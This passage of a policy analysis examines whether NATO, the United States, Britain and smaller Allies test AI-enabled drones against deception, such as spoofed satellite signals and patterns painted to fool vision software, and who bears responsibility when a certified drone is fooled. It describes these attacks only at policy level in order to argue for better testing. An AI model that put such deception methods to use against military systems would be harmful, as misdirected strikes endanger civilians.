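The total of 182 test centres overstates DIANA's capacity to test the drone against deception. DIANA supports start-ups in many technologies, and a centre that tests batteries or underwater sensors cannot help study deceptive markings. NATO does not say how many of the centres can test AI, or how many have staff who know how to attack it. One centre with a skilled red team and permission to transmit false satellite signals would be more useful to the drone's buyer than dozens without them.

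The centres also exist to help innovators develop their products, which is valuable because a company that finds a weakness early can fix it. But a centre that has helped to improve a drone is not the best one to certify it, and a start-up would understandably prefer a helpful centre to a hostile one. The buyer should therefore choose the testers for the final trial.

### The Innovation Ranges and the trials in Latvia

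Larger trials need open land and airspace. In June 2025, Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden signed a letter of intent to create a network of NATO Innovation Ranges. Finland's range, which specialises in communications, held the first event that December. In March 2026, Latvia's range for uncrewed systems began its first campaign of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NATO's timeline lists the campaign's start but no results.

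In *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses mark Europe's counter-drone journey*, Ruitenberg (2026) describes watching interceptors try to bring down other drones during demonstrations on 26 May 2026 at the Sēlija training area, which hosts the Latvian range. The first interceptor from the Latvian company Eraser left its target unharmed, but a later attempt succeeded. Nordic Air Defence's interceptor hit on its first and third tries and missed on its second. Light rain made it harder to see across the two-by-two-kilometre range.

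Two hits in three attempts is encouraging for the companies, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The attempts were also demonstrations in front of officials, and the organisers knew roughly when and where each target would appear.

One system on display, Origin Robotics' Blaze interceptor, was directly relevant to AI deception. It finds its target with radar and then uses computer vision to close in, while an operator decides whether to trigger the warhead. The published result is one successful interception. An enemy could try to defeat the vision software with a pattern on the attacking drone, or try to make a friendly drone look hostile. Testing the system against such deception would require several painted targets, some friendly drones, and an operator who did not know which was which.

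Earlier that month, Latvia had failed to stop repeated incursions by Ukrainian drones, which officials believed Russian jamming had diverted, Ruitenberg reports. The interceptors at Sēlija are meant to bring down such stray drones. The reliability and governability principles concern whether a drone can detect that it is off course and enter a safe state before it crosses a border.

The autumn trials were much bigger. They ran for two weeks in October 2026 at Sēlija and the Ādaži base, under the NATO command that leads the alliance's military adaptation. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Ādažos un Sēlijā norisinās līdz šim vērienīgākais NATO jauno tehnoloģiju eksperiments* (2026) counted nearly 100 companies from more than 20 countries. The trials had three strands:

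- Digital Backbone Experimentation tested the networks and data services that connect sensors, commanders and weapons.
- Next-Generation Targeting worked on a shared picture of targets across countries and systems.
- The Layered Counter-UAS Initiative combined sensors, command systems and weapons against hostile drones.

The ministry's announcement covers field tests, network trials and scenarios that link sensors, uncrewed systems and decision-support tools. It does not mention spoofing or attempts to deceive AI. Deception is also absent from the outline that Lieutenant General Marcus Annibale gave journalists, quoted in *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026). He described the three strands as one chain to "sense, connect, understand, decide, and act", giving commanders "timely, trusted, and traceable options".

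The Latvian trials may have included unreported jamming or spoofing, since armies have good reasons not to disclose how their equipment responds. But neither the ministry's announcement nor NATO's timeline gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a time to stop for any system under deception, so a buyer cannot cite the trials as evidence that a drone resists manipulation.

A connected chain of drones, networks and weapons is well suited to studying how errors spread, so it was a missed opportunity if nobody tried this. Testers could give one drone a false position and follow its report through the network, into the shared picture of targets and on to the weapon, to learn which link, if any, stops the error. A laboratory test of the drone alone cannot show this. The faster the chain works, the less time people have to notice the error.

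The trials' purpose also makes them unsuitable for certifying equipment, though they are a sensible way to develop it. According to Cazalet, they gave companies time on the range to test and improve their products and to work with other manufacturers. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads the command, said the aim was to discover which problems needed solving.

### The 24-month limit and "standards of approval"

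Under the Rapid Adoption Action Plan of June 2025, members aim to complete all this testing, along with purchase and integration, within 24 months. In June 2026, NATO sent a research vessel to the Arctic under the plan to improve its awareness of the region and bring new technology into military use faster (NATO, 2026).

A two-year limit leaves enough time to support a respectable claim about a drone's reliability if testing starts early, but a very strong claim would be hard to support. At ten flights a day, it takes 30 flying days to complete the 300 failure-free trials needed to show that the stop function's failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires 3,000 such trials, or 300 flying days. With 200 days of suitable weather a year, that would take 18 months, and the drone's makers would have to leave the software unchanged throughout. Flying several drones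 at once would shorten this.

Speed can also improve security. Major Modris Kairišs, who heads Latvia's centre for autonomous systems, told Ruitenberg that drones are "a couple of steps ahead" of the means to stop them. In that contest, a drone that spends eight years in procurement will face attacks that nobody imagined when writing its threat model. A force that can field a new drone in two years can probably also field a corrected version quickly.

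A manager who has to cut something from a late project will be tempted to cut the deception trials at the end, because leaders can check the deadline, whereas NATO has published no comparable number for robustness. The plan also encourages members to "accept risk", which is reasonable if a commander knows that the drone misses 30% of painted tanks and decides to use it anyway. Without a trial, the commander does not know what risk the army is accepting. Maven met the 24-month limit, taking about 21 months from the requirement to full operation, but the public still cannot tell how it performs on false data.

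The plan includes creating "standards of approval that build trust", partly to help NATO members test emerging technology and partly to reduce the risk of investing in new products. These standards seem to involve approving particular products, which could fill the gap that a process standard leaves. But NATO has not published what a product must do to gain approval, who would grant it, or how the approval relates to the review board's unfinished or unpublished standard. If investors are the main audience, approval might show only that a product works and that armies want it.

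The first test of the idea may be the counter-drone marketplace that NATO announced at its Ankara summit in July 2026, as part of a plan to invest more than $40 billion over five years. Products in the marketplace are to be "NATO-tested" and "NATO-compatible". A "NATO-tested" label would be very useful to a small army if it came with the use case, the threat model, the software version and the number of failures. If the label means only that an interceptor flew at a NATO range, it could cover a product that missed its target in clear weather, or one whose vision software no tester tried to fool.

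## What member states are expected to test and what they do

NATO has not published a standard that a drone must meet, so the country that builds or buys the drone has to do most of the testing against deception. In its texts, NATO asks members to do this testing but lets them decide how much to do.

### What NATO asks for

The six principles NATO agreed in 2021 are a baseline, so member states may set stricter standards. They may also certify systems through their own procedures, and they can choose whether to use the review board's toolkits.

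The revised strategy of 2024 also calls for "measurable steps" to integrate AI into members' forces, through commitments in NATO's defence planning process. In that process, NATO works out what forces the alliance needs, divides them into targets for each country and reviews progress every two years. A government can't block its own targets if all the other members agree on them. The process is probably NATO's strongest way to influence national forces, but a country that misses a target faces criticism from its allies rather than a fine.

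The targets are secret, so a requirement to test drones against spoofed satellite signals can't be ruled out. The published aim, however, is to integrate AI, and a ministry could make measurable progress towards that by putting recognition software in 50 drones. Counting drones with AI is much easier than finding out how many can cope with a false satellite position.

None of NATO's published texts sets a specific deception test that a drone must pass, requires a member to demonstrate that a stop command works, or penalises a member that skips such tests. Some national rules go further. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing to ensure that a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or seek further input from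 its operator. Senior officials must approve many such weapons before the armed forces field them.

The American directive covers both deception and stopping the system, at least for weapons. It does not set a pass mark, and testers still have to decide which countermeasures are realistic.

### The duty to review new weapons

Separately, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews of weapons. Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway are among the smaller Allies with standing review procedures.

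Article 36 does not mention testing, but lawyers reviewing an armed drone need to know whether its users can direct it at a particular military target. They can hardly judge that without evidence of how often it hits something else. Evidence that false satellite signals can send it to the wrong village is relevant to that judgment.

A ministry could answer that the review concerns a weapon's normal or expected use, and that no lawyer can consider every trick an enemy might try. This is a fair point about unusual attacks, but a much weaker one about spoofing on a front where the enemy transmits false signals every week, because being spoofed is then part of the drone's expected use.

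The duty has two gaps. States do not have to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether the lawyers asked about deception. An unarmed reconnaissance drone might also escape review, even though the guns it directs would not. A drone that supplies coordinates to artillery is arguably part of a "means of warfare", but it is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so a drone whose false report causes the shelling of a farm could fall outside both Article 36 and the American directive.

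| Text | Does it require a deception test? | Does it require a test of the stop function? | What happens if nobody does the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles, 2021 | By implication, under security and robustness | Not expressly | No published penalty |
| NATO's revised strategy, 2024 | Not expressly | Not expressly | No published penalty |
| Article 36 | Not expressly, but a review may need one | Not expressly | The state may have broken the treaty |
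| US directive, 2023 | Yes, for weapons | Yes, for weapons | Officials can refuse approval |

### What GAO found in ten American projects

The United States publishes unusually detailed criticism of its own practice, mainly through the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) examined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for applying its ethical principles for AI, which include reliability and governability. A 2021 memo added six broader tenets, covering areas such as oversight, requirements and monitoring.

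GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and GAO's project summaries were current through March 2026.

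| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Project requirements | 4 said none matched the tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) drew attention to the six projects that had identified risks. The other four, which had identified none, are more worrying, because any system used in war has risks and a team that has found none may not have looked. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain why those four had found no risks.

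The answers about requirements matter for reliability because testers normally check a system against its requirements. If no requirement concerns deception, a drone can pass every test and still be easy to fool. The answers about monitoring matter for governability because an army can't disengage a drone for unintended behaviour unless someone notices the behaviour.

But these answers do not show whether anyone tried to deceive the systems, or to stop them while they were being jammed. A project could have all the right oversight bodies and never have tested its system against a false satellite signal. One of the four projects without matching requirements could have run excellent jamming trials under an older rule for military radios.

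The sample is also very small, at fewer than 3% of the 378 AI projects officials knew of in February 2026, and they thought the real total was higher. GAO cautioned that the results do not generalise to the whole department. Even if GAO had picked the ten projects at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share of such answers anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The evidence about the Pentagon's central support for Responsible AI is stronger, because it does not depend on the sample. The working council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the Pentagon said collaboration would have helped them with problems during that time. The Department of Defense told the council in 2022 to formalise its role through a charter, but the council still had none when GAO reported four years later. Only three of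 the ten jobs in the Responsible AI office were filled in February 2026, and 29 of the programme's 64 lines of work were unfinished that April.

The tenets have limited force. Czyz told NPR that they come from a memo, "not a department instruction". The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and fix the staffing problem. NPR reported that the Pentagon had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

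The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives detailed advice on what to test. It recommends testing for emergent behaviour, which the designers did not plan, and for "calibrated trust", where operators rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies. Both tests would help with governability. A project team that followed this advice and tested the drone under spoofing would learn a lot, but the document is a guidebook that teams are not required to follow.

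### The American test office

GAO's June 2026 report on weapons testing raises a different concern, about who checks the tests. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to independently oversee how the armed services test their weapons. In February 2026, the office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on a fast-track purchasing route, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

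The other 95 or so may still have been tested, because the services run their own trials, but this independent office was not overseeing those trials. The programmes cover many kinds of equipment, so the figure does not measure oversight of AI in particular. Staff at the office nevertheless told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the fast track to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests.

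Defense News traces the gap to a May 2025 order by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, later raised to 45. The cuts surely widened the gap, but they probably do not fully explain it. The fast track lies outside the office's formal mandate, and the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight there, which suggests that coverage was already limited.

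GAO found that the office's whole oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some removals were harmless, such as those of programmes that had finished testing or been cancelled. But staffing fell faster, so there are now almost four programmes for each authorised post, up from about two.

The cyber assessment programme had 10 posts before the order and had recovered to 9 by January 2026, but the land warfare area went from 19 posts to 5. Staff also reported gaps in their expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing. The office is therefore better placed to question how a supplier protects the drone's update server than how the drone responds to a false satellite signal.

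GAO found a greater risk of undocumented faults but did not confirm any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. Hegseth's order had projected savings of $300 million a year and greater efficiency. The Pentagon plans to revise its main testing policies by the end of 2026, in response to GAO's earlier advice to involve testers sooner and test repeatedly. The Army and Navy expect to finish their revisions a year later.

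The test office's public reporting also matters to allies that buy American equipment. POGO (2026), a Washington watchdog group, reports that the office's annual reports and oversight lists have become far less accessible to the public, and has archived copies. An allied foreign ministry may get test results through official channels, but its country's parliament and journalists will find it harder to check what the ministry was told.

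### Britain and the smaller Allies

Britain's rules for military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers the governance, development and assurance of AI throughout its life, including quality, safety and security, and aims to make systems robust and reliable. Testers therefore have to consider attacks as well as accidents, and test the system again as it changes.

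JSP 936 has more authority than the American tenets because it is a directive and they were issued in a memo. But it covers all of the UK Ministry of Defence's AI, so each project still needs its own threat model and pass mark.

The UK Ministry of Defence has had an AI Ethics Advisory Panel since 2021 to advise on and challenge its policies. Its Responsible AI Senior Officers report on how the rules are working.

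Smaller Allies often cannot produce all of this evidence themselves. Lithuania, for example, agreed in 2022 to buy Switchblade 600 attack drones from the United States. These drones destroy themselves when they strike, so each complete live trial uses one up. The 300 trials needed to support a claimed failure rate below about 1% could easily exceed a small army's stock. Lithuania could test receivers and software on a bench without losing any drones, but it would depend heavily on American trials for evidence about the whole attack.

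Estonia ordered long-range attack drones from Israel Aerospace Industries in 2023. Israel is not a NATO member and has not committed to NATO's principles, so only Estonia has a duty under them to ensure that the drones it buys are reliable and governable. The company may still test thoroughly, and Israeli forces have extensive experience with electronic warfare.

Latvia hosts one of NATO's test ranges, which shows that a small country can produce its own evidence as well as use evidence from other countries. A shared range could give Allies access to trials that none of them could afford alone.

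### Whether the principles are still a common baseline

Reliance on American evidence is more of a problem if the United States no longer has the same priorities. In its November 2026 brief on this shift in American policy, the Estonian think tank International Centre for Defence and Security described a "clear cultural gap" between the United States, which puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, and Europe, which concentrates on integrating AI safely, transparently and accountably.

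The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy supports much of this. GAO says the strategy calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing and sets new timelines for development. It also makes the "objectivity" of AI models a primary criterion for buying them, but an objective model can still be unreliable, for example if it mistakes a painted tank for a truck. EconoTimes reports that Hegseth also told the Pentagon's chief AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy, so older safeguards could change.

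The strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military uses. These constraints are the conditions a supplier sets on what customers may do with its product. Removing them gives commanders more freedom, but it does not stop anyone from testing the model against deception or switching it off.

The formal commitments also remain more intact than the think tank's argument might suggest. GAO still describes Responsible AI as the Pentagon's approach, and the Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations for strengthening the programme. The 2023 directive requires more of weapons testers than any published NATO text does. The United States has kept a strict rule for weapons while reducing the staff who independently oversee testing.

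Some of the weaknesses predate the current US administration. The Responsible AI council stopped meeting in late 2024, before President Trump returned to office. GAO's survey ended almost five months before the January strategy appeared, so its results cannot show the strategy's effects, but they suggest that the Pentagon was already struggling to put its principles into practice.

Europe's caution is also easy to exaggerate. European members share the alliance's 24-month target for adopting new technology, and in 2024 NATO called it vital to use the newest AI "as soon as possible" where applicable. The Estonian paper calls for Europeans to speed up, provided that deployment is coherent and safe, and describes adoption across European members as uneven.

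A serious argument for the American emphasis on speed is that soldiers face danger while they wait for equipment. Defense News quotes Hegseth as saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." NATO's own deadline is based on the same reasoning.

Suppose an army loses four soldiers a month on patrols that the drone could replace, and a deception trial would delay the drone by three months. Twelve soldiers would die during the delay. If the trial has a 30% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise kill 20 people, it would save six lives on average, so the army should send the drone now. If the trial took only one month, four soldiers would die during the delay and the trial would still save six lives on average, so the army should test first.

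The effect of delaying a drone for a trial depends mostly on how long the trial takes and whether there is a war. In peacetime, a three-month delay leads to no deaths unless fighting breaks out in those months. Even in wartime, the army could send the drone to the front at once and withhold its coordinates from the artillery until the trial is over. The case for speed therefore supports testing faster, or testing while using the drone in a limited role. It does not justify leaving deception out of the trial, because an untested weakness transfers risk from the procurement office to the troops.

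Hegseth went further in a January speech quoted by NPR, saying the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" here means how well an AI system does what its users want. He may be right about many systems, but judging whether he is right about a particular drone requires some idea of how often the enemy can fool it.

Testing can also save time. GAO found that Pentagon programmes attributed delays partly to problems discovered during testing, and that leading companies get complex products to market quickly by testing early and often. The Pentagon's 2022 plan presented Responsible AI as a way to speed adoption, because people hesitate to use systems they do not trust.

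The principles therefore remain a common baseline in wording, but they are a poor guide to what test evidence exists for a particular weapon. This was probably true before American policy changed. A European buyer should not assume either that an American drone is untested or that its tests match the buyer's needs, so it has to ask for the results.

### A drone certified in another country

Suppose a small Ally buys the reconnaissance drone from a larger one. The seller's testers have flown it 300 times against printed roof patterns and false satellite signals sent from the ground, and it has never failed. In the drone's first month of war, the enemy sends false signals from a small aircraft flying just above it. The drone raises no alarm and reports a tank two kilometres from the tank's real position, so artillery shells hit a farm.

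NATO's text covers both developing a system and considering it for deployment, so the country that develops a system and the country that buys it both have some responsibility for testing it. The buyer also remains responsible for its own weapons review where Article 36 applies.

The text does not say how to divide the work, but each country's resources and knowledge suggest a sensible division. The seller has the recognition model, the source code and probably a skilled red team, so it should test everything in its threat model and tell buyers what it left out. The buyer knows its terrain and its likely enemy, so it should check the seller's threat model against what that enemy could do and test whatever is missing, or pay somebody to do so.

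A simple calculation shows why the comparison matters. Suppose the drone fails in 1% of the attacks that the seller tested for and 50% of those it did not. If a fifth of the attacks the buyer meets are of the untested kind, the overall failure rate is:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%

The certificate is accurate, yet the drone fails almost 11 times as often as a careless reader of it would expect.

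Whether the buyer is to blame for the farm depends on what people knew before the attack:

| Situation | Who should have acted |
|---|---|
| The seller's threat model included airborne transmitters, but its testers skipped them | The seller and whoever certified the drone |
| The seller excluded them, but the enemy was known to use them near the buyer's border | The buyer |
| The seller learned of the weakness after the sale | The seller, by warning every buyer |
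| Nobody had seen or reasonably foreseen such an attack | Nobody the first time, but everyone who flies the drone afterwards |

The hardest case to judge in the example is one where the buyer could have foreseen the attack but could not test for it. Suppliers often keep their models secret. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post from Bot Mutiny, reports that the US Air Force told GAO its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency. If the US Air Force has this problem, a country buying 40 drones will too, with much less bargaining power.

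Even if the seller keeps the code secret, the buyer can still fly the drone near an airborne transmitter and record what happens. Searching for the best roof pattern is much harder without access to the model, so the buyer should ask the seller to run that search or to let an independent red team run it under a confidentiality agreement.

Before signing, the buyer should ask for a contract that provides the full test results, the right to attack the drone in the buyer's own trials, and prompt notice of software changes and newly discovered weaknesses. Even large buyers are still learning how to write such contracts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged American federal agencies to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases.

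Allies could share the cost of trials. If ten of them each paid €3 million for a full trial, they would spend €30 million, mostly on repeating one another's work. If they shared one full trial and each spent €300,000 on testing in local conditions, the total would be €6 million. NATO has offered to act as a platform for exchanging information and good practice, which would suit this arrangement. However, a country may be reluctant to reveal its drones' weaknesses, even to allies.

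Neither the certificate nor the contract changes the duty of the buyer's forces to verify the target as far as feasible. A court would judge them on the information they had or could reasonably have obtained. If they had good reason to think the drone was reliable and no time to check, the new attack might excuse them. The seller's 300 successful trials would be a weak defence if a second drone was available and nobody used it.

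The buyer must then warn the other countries that fly the drone. Until somebody fixes the fault and tests the repair, those countries should confirm the coordinates it provides with another source before firing.
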